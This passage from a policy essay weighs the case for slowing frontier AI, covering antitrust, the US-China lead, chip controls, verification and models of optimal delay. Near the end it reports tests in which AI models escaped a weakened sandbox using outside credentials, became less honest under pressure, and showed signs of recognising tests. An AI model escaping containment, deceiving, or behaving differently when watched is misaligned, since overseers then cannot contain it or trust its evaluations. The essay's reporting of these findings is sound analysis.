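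California's penalty is also small, at up to $1 million per violation. The developer in the earlier example would have lost a thousand times as much, $1 billion, by delaying its model for three months. A fine that small can make a company publish a report, but not give up a release. The risk of damage to its reputation, and of lawsuits that cite a broken framework, may matter more.

State AI laws might not last. In 2025 Congress considered banning state regulation of AI for ten years, without any federal rules to replace it, but the Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1. That December, Trump told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. Newer proposals would offer some federal regulation in return for overriding state laws, or pre-empting them. Companies fairly complain about having to follow many different rulebooks. Mowshowitz would accept a single national rule on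 matters such as deepfakes or the labelling of AI content, but he wants states to stay free to regulate frontier models. Unless Congress passes safety rules of its own, pre-emption would remove most of the binding ones that frontier developers face in the United States.

The EU AI Act's duties on developers of general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and for the most powerful models they include assessing and reducing systemic risks. The argument about postponement mainly concerns other parts of the Act. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the rules for high-risk uses, such as software that screens job applicants, from August 2026 to as late as December 2027. For AI built into products such as medical devices, it proposed August 2028. It did so partly because the technical standards companies needed were late, and partly to make European industry more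 competitive. The proposal resembles Anthropic's rewrite in that both revised a demanding commitment shortly before it would have become burdensome.

### Why companies cannot simply agree to slow down

A joint promise would address the fear of being overtaken, but American antitrust law makes one risky. Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements between companies that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat an agreement among rivals to fix prices or limit output as illegal in itself, whatever their motive. If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agreed to release nothing more capable for six months, a court might see an agreement among three sellers to keep better products off the market. Executives can go to prison for serious violations, and customers can sue for three times their losses.

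Safety is a weak legal defence for an agreement that restricts competition. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the society had forbidden its members to bid against one another on price, arguing that cheap engineering would produce dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the argument because Congress had already decided in favour of competition, so a defendant cannot justify an agreement by claiming that competition itself is dangerous. AI companies that wanted to agree on a slowdown would be making almost the same claim.

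The law allows other kinds of cooperation. Companies may generally share safety research and write technical standards together, because courts weigh the benefits of such work against any harm to competition. They may also lobby together for a law that would slow all of them down. Each may slow down alone and say publicly that it hopes others will follow. The legal risk grows as a standards body moves from setting how models are tested towards deciding when anyone may release them. The plan that Altman and Brockman published in November relies on standards the companies agree on among themselves, so it would carry more legal risk than a limit on the speed of development passed by Congress.

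The government could remove most of the antitrust obstacle to pacing agreements. Congress could exempt agreements that a public agency supervises. The Defense Production Act already protects companies from antitrust claims over some voluntary agreements that the president sponsors for national defence. The Justice Department can also tell companies in advance that it does not intend to challenge a plan, although customers could still sue. The Trump administration has little reason to do any of this while it opposes a slowdown. However, antitrust law does not excuse every failure to wait, because it has never stopped a company from delaying its own model or letting in evaluators who could confirm the delay.

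### Which restraints held

Companies kept to short delays that they chose themselves. Anthropic withdrew its open-ended promise to stop before it ever had to act on it.

| Restraint | How long it held | Cost | Who could end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's open-ended pledge to pause | Two years and five months | Safeguards at what Anthropic calls reasonable cost, but no pause | Anthropic |
| Anthropic's hold on Mythos | About four months | Much of a several-month lead, by Amodei's estimate | Anthropic |
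| Withdrawal of Anthropic's models under export controls | 19 days | Sales and access during that time | The government |
| OpenAI's pause in reinforcement learning | Two weeks, longer for its largest planned run | Delayed research and continuing costs for monitoring | OpenAI |
| Anthropic's delay of pretraining | Due to last until at least January | At least six weeks | Anthropic |
| White House accord | Since September, with no deadline yet due | Mostly the cost of staff and audits | Any signatory |

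Anthropic's hold on Mythos is the best evidence that a company will give up a commercial advantage for safety. But Anthropic had a lead when the hold began and ended it while still in a strong position. In none of these cases did a company let a rival move decisively ahead, which an unconditional promise might require.

Such sacrifices may become harder. OpenAI says its AI agents now do about three days of work for each day a human researcher works. Rodriguez points out that if a company pauses for a month today, its competitors get roughly a month ahead. If a competitor had fully automated its research and was progressing four times as fast, the same pause would put the company behind by four months of progress at today's pace. Keeping a promise to wait a month would then lose the company about as much ground as Anthropic's whole delay of Mythos.

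## If one country slows, does its rival take the lead?

David Sacks objected to slowing down because the United States was "only six to nine months ahead of China" and "every month counts" (quoted in 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*). On this view, a year's delay would hand the lead to an authoritarian government. Amodei accepts part of the argument. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* quotes him warning that if democracies slow down by more than their lead, projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party will pull ahead.

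But how long a country can slow down without losing its lead depends on more than the size of that lead. Chinese developers learn a great deal from American models, so they might slow down too if those models improved more slowly or arrived later. The type of restriction also matters. Keeping a finished model off the market for six months may reduce the lead much less than taking away half of a company's chips.

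### How far behind is China?

Judging by public release dates, Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14 months. An analysis of pacing published in the newsletter ChinaTalk estimates that the American lead is about two months longer, because OpenAI and Anthropic often keep their best models in-house for months while Chinese developers tend to rush theirs out.

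The estimated gap also depends on the test. Håvard Tveit Ihle of the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment found Chinese models four to six months behind on tests with public questions, but eight to ten months behind on private ones, according to Hindustan Times' *China is having another AI moment*. He suspects that Chinese developers train towards the public tests, possibly unintentionally. Trump has claimed a US lead of at least a year, perhaps 18 months. He offered this as a reason not to slow down, but a lead that large would make slowing down less risky.

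All the measured gaps show how long ago American models were as good as Chinese models are today. The blogger scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, distinguishes this backward gap from the forward gap, which is how long China will take to reach the present American level. The two are equal only if Chinese models improve as fast as American models did. At half that speed, a backward gap of seven months would be a forward gap of 14. An American slowdown is risky only if it lasts longer than the forward gap, which can only be forecast.

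### What China gains by following

The Institute for Progress has estimated how much China depends on American models, and ChinaTalk builds on its figures. The leading American companies have about 16 times as much compute as their Chinese rivals. Based on how AI has improved with compute in the past, that should give them a lead of about 13 months. The institute estimates that distillation cuts this lead by about 6.5 months. The remaining 6.5 months is close to the gap that Epoch AI measures.

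A 16-fold advantage amounts to four doublings, so each doubling is worth about 3.25 months:

lead from compute = 3.25 × log₂(American compute ÷ Chinese compute)

By the same formula, recovering 6.5 months through distillation is equivalent to two doublings. 80,000 Hours compares this to giving Chinese companies four times as many chips.

Distillation saves so much because the skills it copies were expensive to develop. American companies now spend more than half their compute on reinforcement learning and related techniques, up from a twentieth in early 2024, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*. A rival that trains on the finished model's answers gets some of the benefit without repeating the trial and error. In one experiment, DeepSeek trained a small model on 800,000 examples from its own most powerful model, and the small model's score on a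 mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8%.

A mathematics test is a narrow measure, though. In Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), the compute savings from distillation vary enormously between tests. The essay's rough guess is that distillation lets a developer reach broadly similar abilities with several times less compute, but not ten times less.

ChinaTalk prefers the word "drafting", after cyclists who save energy by riding behind the leader. Chinese developers can also copy published ideas, steal secrets, and wait a few months to buy training data that American companies paid a premium for. ChinaTalk therefore thinks the total benefit of drafting is a little above 6.5 months, and that without it China would be 13 to 14 months behind. The blog post *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) disagrees. It accepts that answers from frontier models give training a useful head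 start, but argues that they are far from the main cause of Chinese progress. Moonshot, the Chinese developer of Kimi K3, credits the model's gains to changes in its architecture.

American companies have recently begun to make distillation harder, which tests how much it matters. Anthropic reported in September that five Chinese companies had collected more than 180 million messages from its models in five months. It says early evidence suggests its new defences have cut the data collected by 90% to 99%, though it expects attackers to find ways round them. Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, then missed its November date for GLM-5.5. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* cites a person familiar with the matter who blamed the delay partly on these defences. A delay is what we would expect if distillation matters a great deal, but this is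 one anonymous source on one model, and by Raschka's measure Kimi K3.1 Pro was still only about three months behind in early December.

### Limiting compute

ChinaTalk compares two ways of slowing American AI. The government could restrict what companies use to build models, such as compute or AI that automates research. Or it could let them keep building but make them hold finished models back for longer. ChinaTalk concludes that restricting compute would use up part of the American lead, but probably not all of it.

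The table uses the formula above to estimate the American lead if American companies gave up part of their compute and China's stayed the same. One of the last two columns shows the lead if distillation is always worth 6.5 months, and the other shows it if distillation always recovers half the lead.

| Share of American compute given up | Remaining advantage | Lead from compute | Lead left if distillation recovers 6.5 months | Lead left if distillation recovers half |
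|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16-fold | 13 months | 6.5 months | 6.5 months |
| A quarter | 12-fold | 11.7 months | 5.2 months | 5.8 months |
| Half | 8-fold | 9.8 months | 3.3 months | 4.9 months |
| Three-quarters | 4-fold | 6.5 months | None | 3.3 months |

The second assumption seems more realistic for large cuts, since a developer has less to copy as it gets closer to the leader. On that assumption, American companies could give up half their compute and lose less than two months of their lead.

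These are the effects of a single cut, after which American compute grows as fast as before. A rule that slowed that growth would shrink the American lead more the longer it lasted. If American progress fell to half its present speed and China's didn't slow at all, a seven-month lead would disappear after 14 months.

If American companies instead stopped training altogether, Chinese developers could match the last American model by copying, but they would need their own compute to surpass it. The institute's figures imply that this would take about 13 months, rather than the six or seven suggested by the present gap. The true figure is probably somewhat lower, because good copies would also help them with their own research.

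### Holding models back

A release delay also keeps a new model from the developers who would copy it. Suppose an American company finishes a model in January and releases it in March, and a Chinese developer matches it in October. The match comes seven months after the public release, but the Chinese laboratory is nine months behind the American one.

Now suppose a law makes the American company wait until September. If the Chinese developer needs seven months with the American model, it catches up the following April. Customers see the same seven-month gap as before, but the gap between the laboratories has grown to 15 months. If the Chinese developer never needed the American model, it finishes in October anyway, and the public gap shrinks to one month.

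The institute's estimate supports the first case. Without distillation, the Chinese developer would take about six and a half months longer, moving its date from October to April. ChinaTalk therefore expects release delays to preserve the American lead and perhaps widen it. American companies would lose sales in the meantime, though ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese companies would gain all of them.

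However, a release delay is not pacing, because the company can keep using the model to build its successor. The delay therefore does nothing to limit recursive self-improvement. It also gives spies more time to steal the model from the laboratory.

### What could upset these estimates

The simplest way for China to overtake would be to find better algorithms, which would let it do more with the chips it has. It has found more efficient methods before. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek trained R1 with about a tenth of the compute OpenAI may have used for o1, the first reasoning model, though the figure for o1 is a guess. DeepSeek had the advantage of already knowing that reasoning models worked.

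Epoch AI doubts that companies with less compute will usually find better methods first. Most of an AI company's compute goes to experiments, so a company with ten times as much can try more ideas. It can also copy what rivals with less compute publish. But Epoch AI does not rule out a breakthrough by one of those rivals, and a large enough one could erase a lead of a few months whether or not America had slowed down.

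Some Chinese founders think that copying is holding them back. ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, told his staff in July that the company would stop distilling other companies' models, because distillation could keep closing the gap but the company would struggle to overtake that way. He says ByteDance has fallen behind as a result, but it can withstand the setback. Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek warned in 2024 that without more originality China would "forever be a follower", according to AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*. If the founders are right, cutting Chinese developers off from American models would slow them at first but might eventually produce more dangerous competitors.

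Theft could make all these estimates irrelevant. A government that stole a frontier model's weights would have the model immediately, even if its own companies had little compute. It would still need chips to run the model widely and train a successor. Even so, a country that slows down to protect its models' users would be unwise to neglect security against theft.

The estimates also rely on past rates of progress. If AI greatly speeds up AI research, the company with the best models and the most chips to run them on will gain the most. A leading country that banned automated research would then give up the advantage that might have made its lead permanent. Such a ban is meant to prevent a permanent lead, but that is also why a government might refuse to adopt one alone.

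Finally, China might slow down too. In ChinaTalk's *China’s Mythos Moment*, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, recalls that Chinese companies held back models for three to six months in 2023 while regulators wrote rules and worked through the first approvals. Those rules mostly concerned political content, but the same officials could apply them to hacking. MacCarthy (2026) reports in *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* that China is moving towards requiring its most capable models to be closed, partly because it fears that America could use them to attack Chinese networks.

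### Chip controls

The formula depends on the ratio between the two countries' compute, so halving China's supply would win back the 3.25 months that America would lose by halving its own. This is why Amodei combines pacing with export controls. It also helps explain Washington's attention to rented chips.

China makes few advanced chips. The Hudson Institute cites an estimate that Huawei will make only 1% to 2% as much advanced AI computing capacity as the United States in 2026. By the end of 2027, about two-thirds of China's AI compute will come from American chips, according to 80,000 Hours. Some of these chips are bought legally, including more than a million graphics cards that fall just under the export limits, and some are smuggled. But the largest channel has been renting. American rules stopped Nvidia from selling its best chips to Chinese companies, but the companies could still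 rent them in data centres in Malaysia, Singapore and elsewhere.

The Commerce Department moved to close this gap in November, after allegations of Chinese spying involving Nvidia's chief executive. China called the allegations groundless. The new rule took effect on 19 November and covers overseas data centres that supply large amounts of advanced computing to Chinese companies. Some operators that already do so need permission by 17 February 2027 to continue, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). ("SI", for "super intelligence", is the Trump administration's name for AI.) GZERO Media's *The Trump-Xi summit can't escape the fallout of Nvidia's spygate* reports that the rule also requires licences for chip exports to five countries where Washington sees a high risk of diversion.

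Moonshot could be hit hard because it prefers to rent compute abroad. If it loses all of that compute, it expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more. The Shanghai investor Bob Chen called the chip rule and the defences against distillation together a short-term "total lockdown", according to The Korea Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs* (2026).

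The institute's 16-fold figure already counts the compute that Chinese companies rent abroad. If the rule removed a third of all Chinese compute, the American advantage would rise to 24-fold, which is worth almost two more months. The rule's effect may not last. Alibaba says it is training its next Qwen models on its own chips, and the consultant Paul Triolo told VOA that it will become clear in 2027 whether Chinese hardware can sustain long training runs at close to Western performance.

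A country with a larger lead can slow down with less risk of being overtaken, but somebody has to decide when the lead is large enough. Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead America would need to be, and nobody had a clear answer. She worries that "get ahead first" will become a permanent argument against slowing down. To avoid this, a government could state how large a lead it wants, and how it will measure that lead, before it tightens the controls.

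### What inspectors could check

A deal would remove much of the need for a lead if each country could verify that the other was complying. Plan A's joint pause depends on such verification, as would any treaty that limited the speed of training.

Chips are the easiest place to begin, because only a few companies make the best ones. Governments could record who buys them, inspect the stock in data centres, and require chips to report their location. Records alone are not enough, because chips can be smuggled. In one case, smugglers replaced the Nvidia labels on chips with those of an invented brand.

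Large data centres are also hard to hide, since they need a lot of electricity and cooling. But finding a data centre does not reveal who is using it, or for what. 80,000 Hours reports that in 2025, four Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives, planning to train a model on about 300 rented servers and fly home with it. From outside, their work would have looked like any other customer's.

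Inspectors would therefore need to see what the chips are doing. They might install devices that record how much computing a job uses and how the chips exchange data, or ask a developer to repeat part of a training run and compare the results. These methods work best for pretraining, when thousands of chips run closely together for weeks. Reinforcement learning is harder to identify because the model spends much of its time producing answers, as it does when it serves customers. As developers shift compute from pretraining to reinforcement learning, a rule that allows them to run existing models but not train new ones becomes harder to check.

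Inspectors cannot yet confirm that a country is not working on better algorithms, because a few researchers with modest hardware can make real progress. There is also no reliable way to prove that a country has no hidden data centres. Evaluators embedded in a company would notice many violations, but neither the United States nor China is likely to give the other's evaluators employee-like access to its best models.

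Imperfect verification could still be useful. If two countries agreed to use equal amounts of compute and one secretly used twice its share, it would gain a lead of about three months at the present rate of progress. The pact could probably survive that if inspectors found the violation soon enough for the other country to respond. A secret tenfold advantage would break the pact, as would recursive self-improvement that made a three-month lead permanent.

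### Using trade to get a deal

China also needs a reason to sign a pacing deal. The philosopher Simon Goldstein and the law professor Peter Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argue that it will not accept one that leaves it permanently in second place. They want the United States to be ready to encourage a mutual deal by threatening to "throttle" trade.

Suppose China values an unrestricted race at 5, a deal between equals at 4 and a deal that keeps it second at 1. Without any threat, it would rather race. If America threatens trade restrictions that would reduce the value of racing by 2, to 3, China does better by accepting the deal between equals. It would still reject the deal that keeps it second, unless the threatened restrictions reduced the value of racing by more than 4. The threat is therefore more likely to work if the offer is fair.

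The main difficulty is that China can do the same to America. Trump raised tariffs in 2025, then backed down after what GZERO Media calls massive and effective Chinese retaliation. The retaliation included limits on exports of rare earths, metals that many industries need. In October 2026 China proposed 40 additions to its list of controlled technologies, most of them aimed at parts of its AI industry. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) describes the list as a toolbox for exploiting other countries' dependence on China. Carrying out a trade threat would also harm American companies, so Beijing might doubt that Washington would do it.

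The threat also has to end if China agrees to a deal. The November chip rule was a response to evasion of earlier controls, and many of its supporters want to keep China behind no matter what it does. If Beijing expects restrictions to continue after a deal, it gains little by making one. Some restrictions may also give Washington less leverage than it hopes. Washington permits sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China, but Beijing told its AI companies to hold off on buying it because it wanted to protect Chinese chipmakers.

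### Threatening sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that restraint could come from fear instead of a treaty. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang was then head of the data company Scale AI. They call their scheme Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

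Hendrycks and colleagues reason that if one country races for superintelligence and loses control of it, every country is in danger. If it keeps control, it might be able to dominate the others. Either way, its rivals have a reason to stop it first. They could do this with anything from covert cyberattacks that spoil a training run to bombing data centres. Since each country knows this, none dares to make an open bid for dominance. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that the AI superpowers are already in this position, and that governments should make it more stable by stating clearly how they would escalate, building data centres far from cities, and allowing some transparency into them.

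The scheme requires less trust than a treaty. It also addresses the objection that a country that slows down will lose, because its rival could not safely race ahead either. But critics doubt that governments could tell when a rival had gone too far. A missile launch is a distinct event, whereas an AI company improves its models continuously, and its most important advance may be in software, which satellites cannot detect. A government might therefore act too late if it waits for clear evidence, or attack a harmless project if it acts on weak evidence.

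Sabotage might also fail. A developer can keep copies of its weights in several places and restart a spoiled run, so an attack may delay it by only weeks. Bombing a data centre would do more lasting damage, but it could start a war between nuclear powers. The threat of attack also gives countries a reason to hide and fortify their data centres, which would make verification harder. MAIM seems most plausible as a last resort for enforcing an agreement, after inspectors have established what counts as a violation and the countries have tried other responses.

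### Where the talks stand

The American and Chinese governments have begun to discuss accidents and military use, but they have not agreed to limit the speed of AI development. During Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026, they agreed to set up a channel to discuss AI incidents and to hold an AI dialogue in November. Trump immediately ruled out a slowdown. He said that the United States "is not going to be putting on brakes" and that China wanted to stop American progress because America was leading, CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports. China's foreign ministry said that the dialogue would cover AI's benefits as well as its risks, Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports.

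Before the November meeting in Shenzhen, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to share methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). His earlier talks with Vice-Premier He Lifeng had produced few tangible results, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A divided Trump team closes ranks ahead of AI talks with China* (2026).

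Trump and Xi met on 19 November. The next day, Bessent announced that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions made by AI, and that AI should not take major military actions autonomously. In the same interview, he said that American companies had to stay at the frontier as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Frudd's *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* (2026) quotes Trump as saying that both leaders wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes" and would work on them together. Trump gave no details of what the regulations would cover or how either side would check compliance.

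The chip rule came into force on the day of the meeting. China's commerce ministry had already said it was strongly dissatisfied and threatened countermeasures, according to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. Xi said the two countries should manage the differences they could not yet resolve and keep them from escalating.

Chinese distrust also goes deeper than this year's disputes. QOSHE's opinion article *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* (2026) recounts its writer's conversation with a counterpart in Beijing. Reminded that America and the Soviet Union had taken more than a decade to build up nuclear coordination, the counterpart replied, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union."

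Trump and Xi plan to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. There they will also have to deal with tariffs and a trade truce that expires on 10 January.

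## How much delay is worth its cost?

A pacing deal or a speed limit is worth having only if the resulting fall in the probability of catastrophe, multiplied by the loss a catastrophe would cause, is greater than the benefits people give up by waiting.

The simplest way to apply this rule is to count only the lives of people now living. About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year. If AI would prevent every death from the day it arrived, a year's delay would lead to 60 million deaths, while a catastrophe that killed everyone would cause 8 billion. Since 60 million is 0.75% of 8 billion, the delay breaks even if it cuts the risk of everyone dying by 0.75 percentage points. A year's delay is therefore worthwhile if it cuts the risk from 10% to 9%, which would save 80 million lives on average, but not if it cuts the risk only to 9.5%, which would save 40 million.

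AI is very unlikely to prevent every death immediately, since new treatments need trials and time to reach patients. If it prevented a tenth of deaths, 6 million people would die because of a year's delay, and the threshold would fall to 0.075 points. Counting future people also lowers the threshold, because extinction would prevent them from living, while a year's delay would do them little harm. As an example, the table adds 80 billion future people, ten times the present population.

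| Deaths AI would prevent | Who counts | Fall in risk needed to justify a one-year delay |
|---|---|---|
| All | People now living | 0.75 points |
| A tenth | People now living | 0.075 points |
| All | 80 billion future people as well | 0.07 points |
| A tenth | 80 billion future people as well | 0.007 points |

Delay can do more harm than good no matter how many future people are counted. If nuclear war and other dangers carry a 0.1% chance of ending humanity each year, and AI would remove them, a year's delay must cut the risk from AI by at least about 0.1 percentage points to be worthwhile. The threshold is also higher for a smaller AI catastrophe, reaching 7.5 percentage points for one that would kill a tenth of humanity, under the assumptions in the first row.

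A shorter delay is worthwhile with a smaller reduction in risk. A 75-day wait between models would need to reduce the risk by only about 0.15 percentage points, even if it postponed every benefit by 75 days. Evan Hubinger puts the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%. On that estimate, a year's delay is worthwhile if it removes about a thirteenth of the risk. Someone who puts the risk at 0.5% could not justify a year's delay on the assumptions in the first row, even if it removed the risk completely.

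### What faster growth is worth

A delay would also postpone economic growth. The Stanford economist Charles Jones weighs growth against the risk of extinction in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023). In his simpler model, AI makes consumption per person grow by 10% a year, compared with the 2% Americans are used to, but each year of using it carries a fixed chance of killing everyone. Society can stop at any time and keep the wealth it has gained. Society should keep using AI as long as the annual risk, multiplied by the value of a year of life, is no greater than the growth rate.

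Jones expresses the value of a year of life as a multiple of a year's consumption. Americans consume about $40,000 each per year, and a typical estimate values a year of life at about $250,000, so the multiple is roughly six. If the annual risk is 1%, the expected loss from another year of AI equals 6% of a year's consumption and the gain is 10%, so society should go ahead. If the risk is 2%, the loss is 12%, which exceeds the gain, so society should not start.

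As people get richer, life becomes more valuable relative to extra consumption. At a risk of 1%, society should stop when the multiple reaches ten. How long that takes depends on how fast the value of extra consumption falls, which economists describe with a number called γ (gamma). Each doubling of consumption improves life by the same amount if γ is 1, and by half as much as the previous doubling if γ is 2.

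| γ | Years of using AI | Consumption grows by a factor of | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 | 2% |

Jones says he made up the annual risks, so the table is no guide to how long anyone should use AI. It does show that two people who agree about the danger and the growth rate can still disagree about whether the risk is worth taking.

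His second model replaces the annual risk with a single risk at the start, and adds the possibility that AI helps people live longer. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. The next table gives the highest risk of extinction that society should accept.

| γ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption immediately | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
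| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

If γ is 2 or more, even infinite wealth justifies only a small risk, because there is a limit to how much consumption can improve a life. The benefit of living longer has no such limit in the model. The economics literature mostly uses values above 1, and Jones finds lower values unappealing, since at γ = 1 society should accept any risk short of certain extinction in return for infinite consumption. Cures are therefore a much better reason than wealth to take risks with AI, though halving the death rate means doubling life expectancy from 100 years to 200.

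With γ at 2 and infinite consumption, giving more weight to the future through a much lower discount rate reduces the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1% if AI does nothing for health. If AI halves the death rate, it instead raises the acceptable risk from 30% to 91%, because everyone born in future would gain from longer lives too.

These figures compare using AI now with never using it, so they aren't reasons to hurry. Future generations would still get their longer lives if AI arrived a few years late. If the risk is 20%, γ is 2 and AI would halve the death rate, society should prefer using AI now to never using it. But if a year's work would cut the risk to 15%, society should wait, because halving a 1% death rate would save only about one person in 200 during that year.

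Jones acknowledges that he leaves out delay and spending on safety. Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, extended the model to include pauses. The original results were wrong because the code had stopped at a local optimum instead of the best solution overall. With the corrected code, some pause is best for certain input values.

### Bostrom's case for a short wait

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares building superintelligence to a risky operation for a disease that would otherwise kill the patient. He considers only the interests of people alive today and warns that his results do not by themselves support any policy.

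Bostrom assumes that people have an average of 40 years left without superintelligence. If superintelligence goes well, their yearly chance of dying falls to that of a healthy 20-year-old and stays there, which gives them about 1,400 years. On these assumptions, launching it immediately raises life expectancy if the chance that it kills everyone is below 97%. If success adds only 20 years, that chance must be below 33%.

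That is again a choice between now and never. To find the best delay, Bostrom lets safety research reduce the risk by a fixed percentage each year. Let p be the risk today, m₀ the annual death rate before superintelligence (1/40), m₁ the rate afterwards (1/1,400) and r the continuous rate at which the risk falls. The best delay in years is

t = (1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r) ÷ (m₀ − m₁)]

or zero if the formula gives a negative number.

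| Yearly fall in risk | Initial risk 5% | Initial risk 20% | Initial risk 50% | Initial risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 10% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Long delays make sense only if the initial risk is high and safety research makes slow but useful progress. If progress is very slow, people die while they wait and get little in return. A short delay gives most of the benefit if progress is very fast.

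The simple version of the model probably overstates the harm of waiting. A death rate of 1/40 would mean 200 million deaths in the first year, over three times the real number, which Bostrom gives as 170,000 a day. Remaining life expectancy is a poor guide to how many people will die soon, because most deaths will come decades from now, when today's young people are old. If the initial risk is 20% and falls by 10% a year, using the real death rate of 0.75% gives a best delay of about 11 years instead of eight months. The death rate of people now living will rise as they age, but even at 1% the best delay is nearly nine years.

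Bostrom also finds that valuing each future year 3% less than the one before usually favours waiting, because the later centuries of a long life then count for little. With a 50% risk that falls by 1% a year, this discounting raises the best delay from zero to 29 years. If life after superintelligence is also twice as good as life now, the best delay returns to zero.

People's interests in delay also conflict, which the average obscures. For someone with a 5% chance of dying this year, the delay is worthwhile only if it cuts the risk by about five percentage points, while for a healthy 20-year-old less than a tenth of a point is enough. Bostrom therefore thinks giving priority to the worst off would favour an earlier launch, since the old, the sick and the poor have less to lose and less time to wait.

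Safety research may also speed up once the dangerous system exists and researchers can study it. In one of Bostrom's scenarios, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first 3.6 months, 25% a year for the next 12 months and 5% a year for five years after that. A 20% risk drops to about 14% after the first period and 10.5% after the second. The following year would remove only another half a percentage point, so the best pause is 1.3 years. Bostrom advises moving quickly towards artificial general intelligence and then pausing briefly before deploying it, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

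This plan assumes that a developer can keep the finished system safely in the laboratory while researchers study it. The attack on Hugging Face came from models that OpenAI was still testing, so the danger might start before a pause on deployment does. The plan also requires a developer to have over a year to spare. Bostrom likes the idea of a leading company using up its lead this way, partly because the pause ends by itself when a rival catches up. But he notes that current leads last only a few months. A longer pause would require rivals to agree, which would be easier before one of them had the system.

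### Does waiting make AI safer?

Bostrom's and Amodei's plans both depend on what researchers can learn from the models they have. Amodei says the question in 2023 was always what anyone would do with the extra time from a pause, since researchers could learn little about later models from the weak ones they had. In terms of the break-even rule, a pause then would have postponed the benefits without reducing the risk much.

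There is another reason to think he is right about 2023. If a six-month pause had delayed all later progress by six months, researchers would also have got the informative models of 2026 six months later, with no more time between those models and the dangerous ones. By contrast, a slowdown in 2026 lengthens that period. Pausing too early can also do harm, as Bostrom points out, because people may decide the pause was pointless and refuse to pause again.

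But Amodei's argument about 2023 covers only alignment research. He also wants pacing to give the public more time to decide how AI should be used, and governments could have used extra time in 2023 to pass laws and train inspectors.

Evidence from 2026 supports the idea that developers can learn from current models. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Anthropic tested its models on more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an isolated environment meant to contain a model. Most of the tasks could be solved only by escaping. Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of the scenarios, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 3.1% for Mythos 5.2.

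That is a fall of 92% between June, when Anthropic released Mythos 5, and November. If the risk of catastrophe fell as quickly, Bostrom's formula, with the death rates he uses, would give an optimal delay of less than a year, however high the starting risk. But this is only one kind of misbehaviour, and others did not improve. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 was less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models and more often obeyed instructions to state things it knew to be false.

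The improvement also came while Anthropic was developing and releasing new models, so it is evidence that safety work can succeed, but not that the work needed a slowdown. The case for delay has to be that safety work would otherwise fall behind as models become able to do more damage. Fist and Khan report that the length of the software engineering tasks AI can complete doubles about every seven months. If potential damage grew at the same rate, models would have to misbehave about 70% less often each year to keep the overall danger constant.

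*Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz's review of the new model on his blog thezvi, cites an exercise in which teams of experts used AI to plan biological research. Graders estimated that the work done with Mythos 5.2 would have taken 15 working days to reproduce without it, compared with 8.4 days for Claude Opus 5.5, which came out seven weeks earlier. None of the plans scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz tentatively agrees with Anthropic that the risk from misalignment is low, but complains that the company ultimately decides by "vibes" whether a model has crossed a danger threshold.

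Test results are also becoming harder to trust. Suspicion of being tested appeared more often in the outputs of Mythos 5.2 and its public version, Fable 5.2, than in those of any other recent Claude model, and Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. Suppose a model recognises 90% of tests and behaves perfectly in those, but misbehaves in 31% of the rest. Its measured rate of misbehaviour would be 3.1%, but its rate in real use could be close to 31%. Nobody has shown that Mythos 5.2 behaves this way, but a developer cannot rule it out just by running more of the same tests.

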